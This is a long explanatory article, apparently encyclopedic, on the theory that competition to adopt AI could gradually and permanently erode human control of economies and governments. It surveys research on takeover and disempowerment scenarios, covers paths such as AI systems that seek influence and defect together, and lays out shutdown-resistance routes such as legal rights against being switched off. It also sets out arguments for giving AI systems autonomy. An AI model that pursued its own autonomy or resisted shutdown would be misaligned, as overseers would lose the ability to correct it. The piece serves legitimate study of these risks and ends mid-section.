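# Gradual Disempowerment: How Competition to Adopt AI Could Erode Human Control of Economies and Governments

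## The claim and its origins

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems as AI incrementally replaces people, without a sudden takeover. Researchers who take it seriously think the loss could become permanent even if every AI system does what its owner wants and nobody plans the result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the owner of a furniture business notices that rivals that let AI systems do their purchasing pay less for timber and seldom run short, so she does the same. She then hands over hiring, because the rivals' software fills a vacancy in a day and her personnel office needs a month. Stock and staffing now change by the hour, too fast for directors who meet four times a year, so they begin to approve whatever strategy an AI system drafts for them. Each step made sense when she took it, but she now has very little say in what the business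 she owns does. The buyers and recruiters have left, nobody still at the company can do their work, and going back would mean charging more than competitors that kept using AI.

For one company, that is a management problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked what would follow if the same thing happened in most companies, government departments and media outlets at about the same time. They concluded that humanity as a whole could lose the ability to steer its own future, and might never get it back.

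### How it differs from takeover and misuse

Most work on large-scale AI risk has dealt with two other scenarios. In a sudden takeover, an AI system acquires goals its makers did not intend, perhaps hides them, and then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to carry out a cyberattack or develop a new biological weapon. Both scenarios have a culprit and a moment when things go wrong. Safety researchers have accordingly focused on keeping models honest and testing them for dangerous capabilities, but the furniture company's software could pass every such test.

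The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), writing that the scenario does not require any AI system to disobey, misunderstand its instructions, revolt or collude with others. Ordinary self-interest is enough, and Kulveit and colleagues give existing examples: AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states race each other in AI research, and some people with AI partners try to reduce the stigma of such relationships.

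Power concentration is a separate worry, in which a few people gain control at the expense of the rest, so some humans remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but think a good deal of power might pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally.

"Gradual" describes how people would lose control, in many small steps, and doesn't specify how much time they would have to respond. Mowshowitz takes it to mean gradual compared with an overnight takeover, so the process could still take only a few years. He cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that suggests five to ten years. Nobody has derived these figures from data.

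### The basic terms

A societal system is a large arrangement of people and rules that produces collective outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, the state and culture, but think similar arguments would apply to research or law.

The alignment of a societal system is the degree to which it produces what the people living under it want. The term comes from AI research, where it usually describes an AI system that does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues use it for both AI and societal systems. They explicitly leave aside whether present systems are ethical or just, so a state could be highly aligned by this definition while carrying out its citizens' wishes to mistreat other people.

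People keep these systems aligned partly through explicit control, which means deliberately steering them by voting, regulating, striking and boycotting. Less visibly, people also rely on implicit alignment, the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, taxes, spending or consent. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example. A rich city needs no law to make coffee available, because farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it to earn a living. Customers can pay for it mainly because they are paid for their own work. If they lost their wages and nothing replaced that income, café owners would have no commercial reason to serve them.

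Explicit control and dependence on people overlap more than their definitions suggest. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Much explicit control may rest on dependence in the same way.

Intent-aligned AI is an AI system that tries to do what its developer or user wants. When one system serves one person or body, researchers also call this single-single alignment. Most technical safety work aims at this kind of alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider necessary but insufficient. The furniture company example shows why it might be insufficient, since the purchasing software did exactly what the owner asked.

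### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into six claims. Some are descriptive, some are causal, and the last includes a value judgement, so different kinds of evidence are relevant to them.

1. **Present systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to (empirical).** This is the easiest claim to check and also the easiest to overstate. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the conclusion, thinks that these systems often do a terrible job and get away with it because modern societies have so much surplus to waste.

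2. **Explicit control and dependence on human labour and thought are what keep the systems aligned (causal).** Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of dependence is hard to see, since nobody has ever observed its absence. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work.

3. **If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want (causal).** This is a conditional forecast. It says what follows if AI replaces human work and thinking on a large scale, and leaves open whether AI will.

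4. **Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did (causal).** The claim needs an empirical premise, that such rewards exist, which few would dispute: the tobacco industry spent decades and a great deal of money on shaping policy and public attitudes. Whether AI systems would chase such rewards harder than a human marketing department is the open part.

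5. **The systems depend on each other, so a loss of alignment in one can worsen it in another (causal).** A company can turn wealth into political influence and then use the influence to become wealthier. The same connections also allow a government to restrain a company, so the claim depends on which way the influence mostly runs.

6. **If several systems drift together, people would probably become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and that would be an existential catastrophe (causal, then a value judgement).** At the extreme, people might be unable to secure even food. But Kulveit and colleagues also count milder outcomes, in which people stay comfortable and merely lose their influence. Somebody who sees little wrong with a comfortable life of that kind could accept everything up to this point and still reject the word "catastrophe".

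The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Part of that claim is close to true by definition, since a government that looks after people because it needs them loses that reason when it stops needing them. But constitutions, property rights and habit might each give it other reasons to look after them. It is also not obvious that explicit control must weaken, because on paper a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues offer a thesis that can be tested against history. They think that rulers extended rights to ordinary people largely because states needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers would lose less by taking those rights back once that need fell.

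The argument has two further premises that are not on the list. The first is that AI becomes more competitive than people in almost all social roles, including companionship. If AI couldn't do large areas of work, the people in those areas would keep their leverage. The second comes from Mowshowitz, who suggested adding a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act on their own, with no owner in practical control, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. He proposed it after reading a response to the paper by the economist Tyler Cowen, who, on Mowshowitz's account, assumed that humans would own every AI system and therefore control it. If Cowen is right, the owners at least would keep their influence, and the remaining danger would be concentration of power.

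None of the six claims is based on a measured fall in human influence. Kulveit and colleagues use economic reasoning and historical parallels to argue about a possible future, and their one graph of wages rising and then collapsing comes from a simplified model of automation. For later work, they suggest measuring things such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the share of widely consumed content that humans create. They call the risk "substantial" but give no probability. They do quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction.

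### Where the idea came from

Most parts of the claim existed well before 2025. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under the second half of this definition, a future in which people survive can still be a catastrophe. He sorted such risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or nearly so. One of his whimpers was the erosion of human potential or values through evolutionary competition, and he warned that this process might be impossible to halt once it had started, so early choices could determine the outcome. But Bostrom was thinking of a very distant future, and he put badly programmed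 superintelligence under bangs and shrieks. The link between gradual loss and AI in the everyday economy came later.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea an economic form in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and finally its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, whose batteries now go into trucks carrying raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously while serving nobody. In his smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade indefinitely.

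Alexander also raised good objections to his own story. He argued that the first companies must sell to humans, the next to those companies, and so on, so a loop that excludes people should form only by accident. Humans should also be the shareholders at the bottom of every chain of ownership, although he was unsure of this. He still worried that a hundred layers of companies, each departing slightly from what the layer below wanted, might end up very far from what any person wanted. He didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would emerge abruptly from a laboratory before such an economy could form.

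Three years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the problem from companies to the direction of society as a whole. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he observed that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly and badly for the rest. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out whom to support. He argued that machine learning widens that gap. As institutions hand more over to it, they get better at hitting targets that once tracked what people cared about, and human reasoning has less influence over where society is heading. People do get richer for a while, everyone may never agree at any one point that things have gone wrong, and a state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a second,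 more violent path, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves spread through society and then fail or defect together.

Christiano's argument closely resembles the 2025 one. One large difference is that he was describing what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment and AI systems pursue the wrong target or seek influence for its own sake. The claim made by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on that failure. This makes it more ambitious but also harder to establish, since AI systems that serve people faithfully could presumably help those people notice the problem and resist.

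*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) questioned whether it is enough to study one person delegating to one AI system, and set out a research programme extending from this case to many people delegating to many systems. It also listed human enfeeblement as a type of risk. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with five others. Between the two papers, Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that deal mainly with one another, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh described an existential risk that builds up from many smaller AI harms.

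In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues named the argument, extended it from the economy to culture and the state, and described how losses of human control in one could contribute to losses in the others. A version with the same argument appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic meetings, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its abstract makes one small change, replacing "human interests" with "human preferences". This is closer to the paper's definition of alignment, which concerns what people want rather than what is good for them.

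Early coverage came from specialist AI outlets such as The Decoder, which summarised the paper in *Study warns*. By 2026 the idea had reached general news and policy research. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained it with the example of a hammer manufacturer whose owner reluctantly dismisses her workers after a competitor buys robots. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND described a model that he and the mathematician Alvin Moon had built of how people could lose their agency to AI. In one of its mechanisms, people still make the final choice, but only among options that AI systems have selected.

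All this attention is evidence that people find the argument plausible, not that it is true. The same goes for *The Silent Consensus*, a more surprising report from inside the industry, which Dean W. Ball published in October 2026 and adapted from a lecture at Harvard. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving his own views. He described a company whose managers give up control because human involvement only slows it down, and wrote that many people in technology quietly regard the resulting loss of human primacy as inevitable. Some of them welcome it and others are resigned to it. He bases this on his impression of what people say in private or leave unsaid, not on a survey. He strongly rejects the outcome but concedes that it is difficult to describe how humans would stay in charge alongside machines far more capable than they are.

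## What losing influence means, and when it would be an existential catastrophe

Human influence is people's ability to change outcomes by acting on what they want. A person had some influence over a decision if wanting the opposite, and doing what she could to get it, would have changed the decision or made a different one noticeably more likely. If this would have made no difference, she had no influence, even if she was delighted with the decision.

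Influence comes in degrees, and groups of people often have influence that their members lack individually. One voter almost never decides an election, but a million voters who change their minds often do. Claims about humanity losing influence are about this collective influence.

Having influence is different from living well, holding a title or doing the work, although they usually go together. Kulveit and colleagues compare extreme economic disempowerment to the situation of cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor affect. The cattle could be healthy and still have no influence, while a prisoner whose hunger strike changes a law has influence despite a miserable life. People can also influence work they barely do. Someone who types one sentence into an AI system and gets back a forty-page report wrote almost none of it, but she still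 had a lot of influence over it if a different sentence would have produced a different report. She had less influence over the details, which she never thought about.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw a similar line in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. On their account, to have meaningful agency, people need suitable institutions through which they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every part of the infrastructure.

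One weakness of the definition is that people can meet it even if somebody has made sure they will never want anything different. They count as having influence because they would get something different if they wanted it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that shaping what people believe and want is a way to exercise power over them. He doesn't count this as a loss of influence over civilisation, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Influence can't require preferences that nobody has shaped, because culture has always shaped what people want. A reasonable fix is to also ask whether people could have learned about the alternatives and considered them.

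### Relative loss, absolute loss and delegation

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct the use of 90. Decades later, it produces 10,000 units and people direct 500. They direct more than five times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues expect such growth to hide the change, because the usual measures of prosperity would look excellent.

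Bales explains why the two quantities can diverge by distinguishing power over other people from power to do things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power to do more with her life, and so do the patients. AI systems could therefore become far more capable without making any person less capable, although they might also take land, energy or materials that people need.

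People are absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure even their basic needs or affect outcomes that matter to them. A population with plenty of food but no say in where it lives, what its children learn or which laws it must obey would also be absolutely disempowered.

The word "disempowerment" can confuse readers when it has no adjective. Matthew Barnett, in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, complained that the word was too vague to distinguish a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live very well from much worse outcomes.

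Power concentration and voluntary delegation can also look like a loss of human influence from the outside. Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the 2025 paper, that most of the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment end in power concentration unless AI systems are misaligned. In voluntary delegation, people hand over a task or decision but can still take it back.

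| Condition | Living standards | Who can still change major decisions | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative disempowerment | Steady or rising | People, over a shrinking share | Human incomes rise while the human share of spending and decisions falls |
| Absolute disempowerment | Often very poor, but possibly comfortable | Almost nobody | Even united public pressure changes nothing important |
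| Power concentration | Good for a few, uncertain for the rest | A few people | Changing those people's minds changes the outcome |
| Voluntary delegation | Usually no worse | Those who delegated | They can dismiss the delegate at a cost they could bear |

These conditions can follow one another. The owner of the furniture company at first delegated decisions voluntarily, but later she could hardly use her right to take them back.

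### Hard cases

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument use the British king to suggest how people could lose influence but remain the nominal source of authority in a state that AI systems run. British officials still collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors date back to roughly the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but if the present king wanted a lower duty on wine, the duty would not change.

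Critics of the comparison point out that kings lost power by force or under the threat of it. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. James II also defied Parliament, and lost his throne. George III's American colonies rebelled over taxes. Louis XVI's execution showed later monarchs what could happen if they resisted, so the British ones gave up most of their remaining power without a fight. On this reading, the decline of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. Some of these critics add that persuasion played a part, since aristocrats read arguments for popular government and sometimes came to agree.

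The history is poor evidence that rulers can lose power without noticing, and it describes power passing from some humans to others rather than to AI. But the king's present position still shows that someone can keep formal authority without having any influence.

Kulveit and colleagues offer Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work, and have also helped spread cultural knowledge and build closer ties between tribes. In some respects these cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might have a similar future beside a much larger AI culture.

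Whether that would count as disempowerment depends on what people are supposed to influence. Vladimir Nesov asked "Direction of which civilization?" in response to a definition that mentioned only "civilisation". Just as a small country can be sovereign without directing its neighbours, people might govern a well-resourced human civilisation inside a larger one that they don't control. The Indigenous example also shows the risk in that arrangement. States took most of the land by conquest and broken treaties, and a small community controls its own affairs only while its powerful neighbour respects that control.

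A shareholder who doesn't understand the firm is in a better position than the king, because she can sell her shares or join other shareholders in replacing the directors. Her ignorance matters less than whether she would find out if something went wrong, and whether the firm would change course if she and the others objected. If her only reports come from the managers she is supposed to judge, her vote may give her very little influence. Whether ownership would keep people influential in an automated economy is a separate economic question.

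A patient has no control during an operation. But she chose the surgeon, consented to the operation and could have refused it, and the surgeon answers to a hospital and the courts. Bales uses a similar case, an honourable basketball coach who tells the players what to do with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over them, but it would be odd to call them disempowered. Surgery adds a complication because some operations, such as amputations, can't be reversed. A person can exercise influence by making a choice that removes later choices, but she can't easily make such a choice on behalf of everyone who will ever live.

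### How much control do people have now?

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the condition and direction of civilisation. People can lose influence only if they first have it, and on this basis David Manheim objected that "control we currently have" is poorly defined and that most writers leave it implicit.

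Manheim tried to make the idea of human influence concrete. In the extreme version, whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. That is slightly overstated even now, and versions that require less than unanimity fail outright. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model, they can't reliably make this happen, because the company has legal protections and the state must follow procedures. Even a very large majority might fail, and would certainly be slow. Manheim thinks a critic could fairly say that none of this is new and that AI has had little to do with it, since companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power.

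David Krueger disagreed about AI's role, at least in the last couple of years. He would also include older technologies for processing information and modelling people, such as algorithmic trading and marketing, which help turn money into influence. Krueger tends to see gradual disempowerment as continuing a historical trend. He said that David Duvenaud, his co-author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, would instead stress a break at the point where people become redundant. Manheim answered that the trend is at most a couple of decades old unless it covers technology in general, and Krueger roughly agreed.

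Manheim's complaint is strongest against claims that the loss is already under way, because nobody can show a decline from a starting point that nobody has measured. It is weaker against the forecast about where things could end, because even slow and unreliable influence is far from none. The citizens in his example can't close the data centre this month, but if they care enough they can elect people who will change the law.

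### When the loss would be an existential catastrophe

By Bostrom's definition, losing influence could be an existential catastrophe without anyone dying, but only if the loss were permanent and drastic. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way of restoring it. It could happen to a large and prosperous population. They add that calling it existential involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

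Having little influence is therefore one thing, and being unable to regain it is another. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate symbols for them. H(t), between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective agency people have at time t. Q stands for the probability that they will keep or eventually regain meaningful agency, given some hazardous process F. If E is the permanent loss of agency, then

Q = P(not E | F), so P(E | F) = 1 − Q.

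Two invented countries show how H and Q can differ. In the first, people have handed nearly everything to AI systems, so H is 0.2, but they have kept trained staff, alternative suppliers and contracts they can cancel, so Q is 0.95. In the second, H is still 0.7, but Q is only 0.4 because the last engineers who can run the power grid are retiring and a new law bars any change to the AI systems' authority. People in the second country have more influence today, but a 60% chance of losing it for good, compared with 5% in the first. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such values, and they stress that nobody has calibrated either quantity.

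They also show why an ordinary disaster calculation can leave gradual disempowerment out. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let q be the probability of avoiding all three existential outcomes if C happens. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

P(C) × (1 − q) + P(existential outcome without C).

Gradual disempowerment can happen without an acute disaster, so it belongs in the last term. Anyone who estimates only the chances of disaster and recovery in effect sets that term to zero.

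### What could make the loss permanent

Lost skills are the most familiar obstacle. People and companies have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to make worthless, so training may decline even before AI can do the job. After a generation, nobody may be left who can take the work back. GideonF describes a more extreme case, a society that depends so heavily on automated organisations that shutting them down would be catastrophic and the old backups could no longer replace them. People can relearn skills, however, if they have time, records and something to live on meanwhile, so this obstacle by itself makes recovery slow and expensive.

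Lost bargaining power is harder to regain. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but Kulveit and colleagues note that all of them still relied on people. This gave their subjects some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems did the work and staffed the security forces, people might have nothing to withhold that a government needed. Past recoveries from tyranny would then be weak evidence of future ones, because governments' reliance on people, one of the main causes of those recoveries, would be gone.

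People could also lose the means of restoration themselves, such as the off switch, the legal right to use it, or the ability to agree on when to do so. GideonF assumes that engineers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and don't resist, and still finds eight ways for the loss to become permanent. Several need no disobedient machine:

- Owners might remove the switch on purpose, because they have come to regard the systems as beings with rights, or because they fear that a rival or a hacker will press it.
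- Legislators might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down and protect it with an eternity clause, a constitutional provision that forbids its own amendment.
- Organisations that use their veto over AI decisions might lose to organisations that never do, until only the second sort are left.
- Everyone might prefer a general shutdown but want the others to go first, since whoever waits can overtake them.

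These eight scenarios are abstract and have no probabilities attached, and they come from an interim summary that GideonF published to get criticism. One of them, in which a few people hold all the power, doesn't by itself meet GideonF's definition, because those people still have influence. GideonF also accepts that legislators can usually change a law again, and that automated companies could run almost everything for any length of time without permanently disempowering humans, as long as humans could still coordinate to stop them.

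A long period without recovery doesn't establish that a loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki would require anyone who claims permanence to explain why each realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Nobody has yet done this in any detail for gradual disempowerment, but GideonF has made a start by listing which routes could close and how.

### From lost influence to extinction

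Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could lead to human extinction. In one route, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they can use them more profitably, and food becomes unaffordable even as the economy grows quickly. In a second route, people account for so little spending that nobody maintains the supply chains they need to survive. Entertainment and other goods that take mainly thinking to produce might still be almost free. Ideology might also do more damage than in the past, because a movement that wanted humans gone used to need human followers, and AI systems could sustain one without them.

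Bales points out that people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions on which its survival depends. If AI systems without that concern made those decisions instead, this safeguard would weaken, and the risk of extinction could increase even if nobody intended to cause it.

Critch gave the most alarming estimate, a personal one, of a 50% chance that gradual loss of control ends in extinction. He called this an "additional" chance that humanity faces once developers have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He placed 40 of the 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. He thought that companies would most likely automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and that pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them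 would then kill everyone.

Human extinction would require more steps than a comfortable but permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a process able to wreck global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors, because people live almost everywhere, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. In a very rich economy, keeping the human population alive might cost a tiny fraction of output. For everyone to die, whoever controlled the resources would have to be unwilling to spend even that, or unable to protect people from the side effects of other activities. This makes the pollution and war that Critch describes more plausible causes of extinction than poverty alone.

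### Could losing influence be good?

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, disputes the assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. He thinks it would be wrong for AI systems to take power by force, but that it might well be good for people to transfer power to them peacefully through legal and economic processes.

Barnett compares humans to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost relative power, but growth meant that an individual aristocrat needn't have become poorer, and the change greatly benefited everyone else. Few people now wish that the aristocrats had prevented it. Barnett thinks AI systems may also have interests that matter morally, in which case humans who held on to power would resemble the aristocrats, or parents who refused to let their children grow up. He responds to the worry that a weak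 humanity would be at the mercy of strong machines by arguing that every individual is already at the mercy of everyone else, yet is protected by law. He adds that retired people live on property and pensions without selling their labour.

Sceptics have asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have devised a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. They also doubt that people could keep their property if AI systems consistently earned higher returns on theirs. Barnett's example of retired people is also less reassuring than it seems. The workers who pay for pensions and enforce property law are often the children of pensioners, and nearly all expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to support retired people that AI systems would not have.

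The aristocracy comparison also depends on who gains. The merchants and workers who rose as the aristocrats declined could enjoy their new prosperity, but nobody knows whether AI systems can enjoy anything. If they can't, peaceful disempowerment might lead to what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing with nobody conscious left to benefit. Even if people lived comfortably, Kulveit and colleagues would still count disempowerment as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. Barnett's argument is strongest if AI systems have morally important interests and the law keeps protecting people who have no power to defend it, but both conditions are uncertain.

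Davidson objects that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Letting it make decisions could give people more effective control over what happens to them, just as a patient has more control over an illness with a good surgeon than by operating on herself. He compares keeping humans in charge, which could be a grave mistake, to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. This objection doesn't depend on the interests of AI systems.

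This is persuasive if the AI is aligned in the required sense, but it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A system that faithfully serves a government department may not serve the citizens, or even the minister, who could end up approving whatever it recommends. One that serves a president could make him a dictator. Whether AI that does what its owners want would prevent the loss of influence is a separate, major dispute.

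An essay from the research organisation Forethought accepts that some kind of handover to AI is desirable but cautions against choosing the wrong kind. It favours entrusting the future to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics, even where their conclusions depart from current practice, rather than to systems that roughly copy the values people have now. One Forethought reader replied that we can't trust the moral reasoning of a being that has never faced real pain or the possibility of extinction. Another agreed that handing over to virtuous AI could be good under ideal conditions.

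People who are unsure which of them is right have a reason to keep any handover revocable. They will need the right to dismiss the AI systems if the systems turn out badly, and they lose little by keeping it if the systems turn out to be wise. A revocable handover could give Davidson most of what he wants without the permanent loss that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. But competition may make that right hard to keep, because a company that pauses its AI systems to check their decisions, or keeps people trained to replace them, may fall behind companies that do neither.

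## Competitive pressure as a cause of delegation

Competitive pressure is the gain from adopting a practice that rivals may also adopt, plus the loss from refusing. It could explain why people would keep handing decisions to AI systems even if most would rather not. The owner of the furniture company, for example, wanted to pay no more for timber than her competitors did, and never wanted to stop running the company.

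The argument has five premises: human oversight takes time and money; it becomes a greater burden as AI gets faster; organisations that cut it gain; those that keep it either lose business to the others or copy them; and nobody can halt the process by agreement, because no agreement binds everyone. Each is plausible but open to a reasonable objection.

### The premises and the objections to them

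Oversight costs money because someone has to be paid to do it, and it slows the work, which has to wait for review. Kulveit and colleagues, writing in early 2025, add that the law makes people more expensive to employ through minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, and that AI had few equivalent costs at the time. A human expert also needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. But oversight also saves money by catching expensive mistakes, and some customers will pay more for something a person has checked. A hospital might lose patients if it advertised that no doctor looked at its scans.

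The faster an AI system works, the larger the share of a job's time that is spent waiting for human review. If an employee takes a week to write a plan and her manager takes an hour to check it, the check adds little delay. If an AI system writes the plan in a minute, the check takes sixty times as long as the writing. Managers can reduce the delay by checking only a sample of plans or only the most consequential ones. They could also ask a second AI system which passages to read, although they would then be delegating part of the oversight as well. Speed also helps little where something else limits the pace, as in forestry, where timber takes decades to grow.

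Kulveit and colleagues think companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, possibly so large that they couldn't compete. They base this on their expectation that AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, not on a comparison of companies that kept oversight with companies that dropped it. Whether organisations gain by cutting oversight depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and who bears the consequences, so a company that drops it too early could do worse than its cautious rivals.

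Even where careless companies do gain, careful ones may survive for a long time if something protects them, such as a patent, a licence or a loyal clientele. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates the limits of such protection with Microsoft, which kept Internet Explorer in use by requiring it for certain websites and preventing people from removing it. Microsoft's monopoly delayed the switch to better browsers by years, but people eventually made it. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and copied a rival, moving to a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Careful companies could likewise drop oversight by copying their rivals, without any of them going bankrupt.

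The premise about agreements is weakest inside a single country, where one government can impose the same rule on every company, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. Critch and Russell (2023) use food safety as a precedent in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. Small amounts of lead in food damage people's minds too slowly for anyone to notice from a single meal, yet American regulators keep lead out by testing and by making shops keep records. No regulator covers every country, so a company under strict rules may still face a foreign competitor under lax ones. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could stop the competition, but says it would have to be unprecedented. The premise is easier to defend as a prediction that countries won't agree in time than as a claim that they can't.

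### One company's decision, with invented numbers

A sensible company might drop a review that everyone else would want it to keep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes decisions in batches and that paying a person to review a batch costs 4. Without the review, the batch has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, which the review would have prevented. A failure costs the company 200 and costs society as a whole, including the company, 1,000. The expected loss from skipping the review is then 2 for the company (1% of 200) and 10 for society (1% of 1,000), so the review costs more than the company's expected loss but less than society's.

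| Who bears the cost | Expected cost per batch with review | Expected cost per batch without review |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 8 |
| Society as a whole | 4 | 10 |

The company saves 2 by dropping the review, and society loses 6. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and pollution is the standard example.

A monopoly with the same costs would also drop the review, so this result doesn't depend on competition. Competition matters if the owner cares about the other 8 and wants to keep the review. Her costs are then 2 higher per batch than her rivals', and if customers choose on price, she may not be able to pay for it for long.

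Rare failures also make it hard to learn from other companies' mistakes. After 20 batches without review, about 82% of the companies that dropped it have had no failure (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), and each has saved 80. A manager looking at the companies that stopped checking will see that most came to no harm. Hendrycks predicts something similar within a single company, where overseers check the AI's work carefully at first, and the company removes them in the name of efficiency after months or years without a correction.

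With the same costs, the review benefits society whenever the chance of failure is above 0.4%, but it benefits the company only above 2%, so their interests conflict between those two figures. If AI became so reliable that the chance of failure fell below 0.4%, dropping the review would be right for everyone. At a 1% chance of failure, a law that made the company pay at least 400 for each failure, instead of 200, would give it a reason to keep the review.

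Faster AI shifts the range of failure risks over which society and the company disagree about a review. If the delay raises the cost of a review from 4 to 12, the review is worthwhile for society only when the chance of failure is above 1.2%, and for the company only when it is above 6%. At the original 1%, even a government that cared about every citizen equally would now drop the review.

Companies can contribute to gradual disempowerment without being careless. The table includes the damage from failures but omits the influence that people lose when they stop reviewing. One company's review may have almost no effect on whether humanity can still direct its economy. But if a million companies each drop a review that isn't worth its price, the combined effect could be large, and none of them will have included it in their calculations.

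### How quickly delegation could spread

Suppose companies that delegate without review have 1% of a market, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that those odds grow by a constant proportion g each quarter, as customers switch to these companies and other companies copy them. After n quarters the odds are

(1/99) × (1 + g)ⁿ.

The delegating companies have half the market when the odds reach 1, which takes n = ln 99 / ln(1 + g) quarters. If g is 5%, that is about 94 quarters, or more than 23 years. If g is 30%, it is about 18 quarters, or four and a half years. These growth rates are invented too.

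In both cases, about half of that time passes before delegating companies have even a tenth of the market. A regulator who waited until then would have roughly eleven years left at 5% growth a quarter, but only about two at 30%. In Benjamin Todd's summary, gradual disempowerment might take five to ten years. If half the market is the point that matters, that timeline would require growth of about 12% to 26% a quarter.

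A constant growth rate is a strong assumption. The first companies to delegate will probably be those with the most to gain, and the last may serve customers who insist on dealing with people, so growth could stop well short of the whole market. But companies may also copy each other more eagerly once a practice looks normal. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the argument depends on the strength of the pressure. Delegation grows in both cases, but a society has a generation to respond in one and less than five years in the other.

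### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a story in which this process runs to completion. They classify AI risks by who is accountable, and place the story among risks for which no single group is accountable. Their real-world example of such a risk is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People were able to intervene and reverse the damage.

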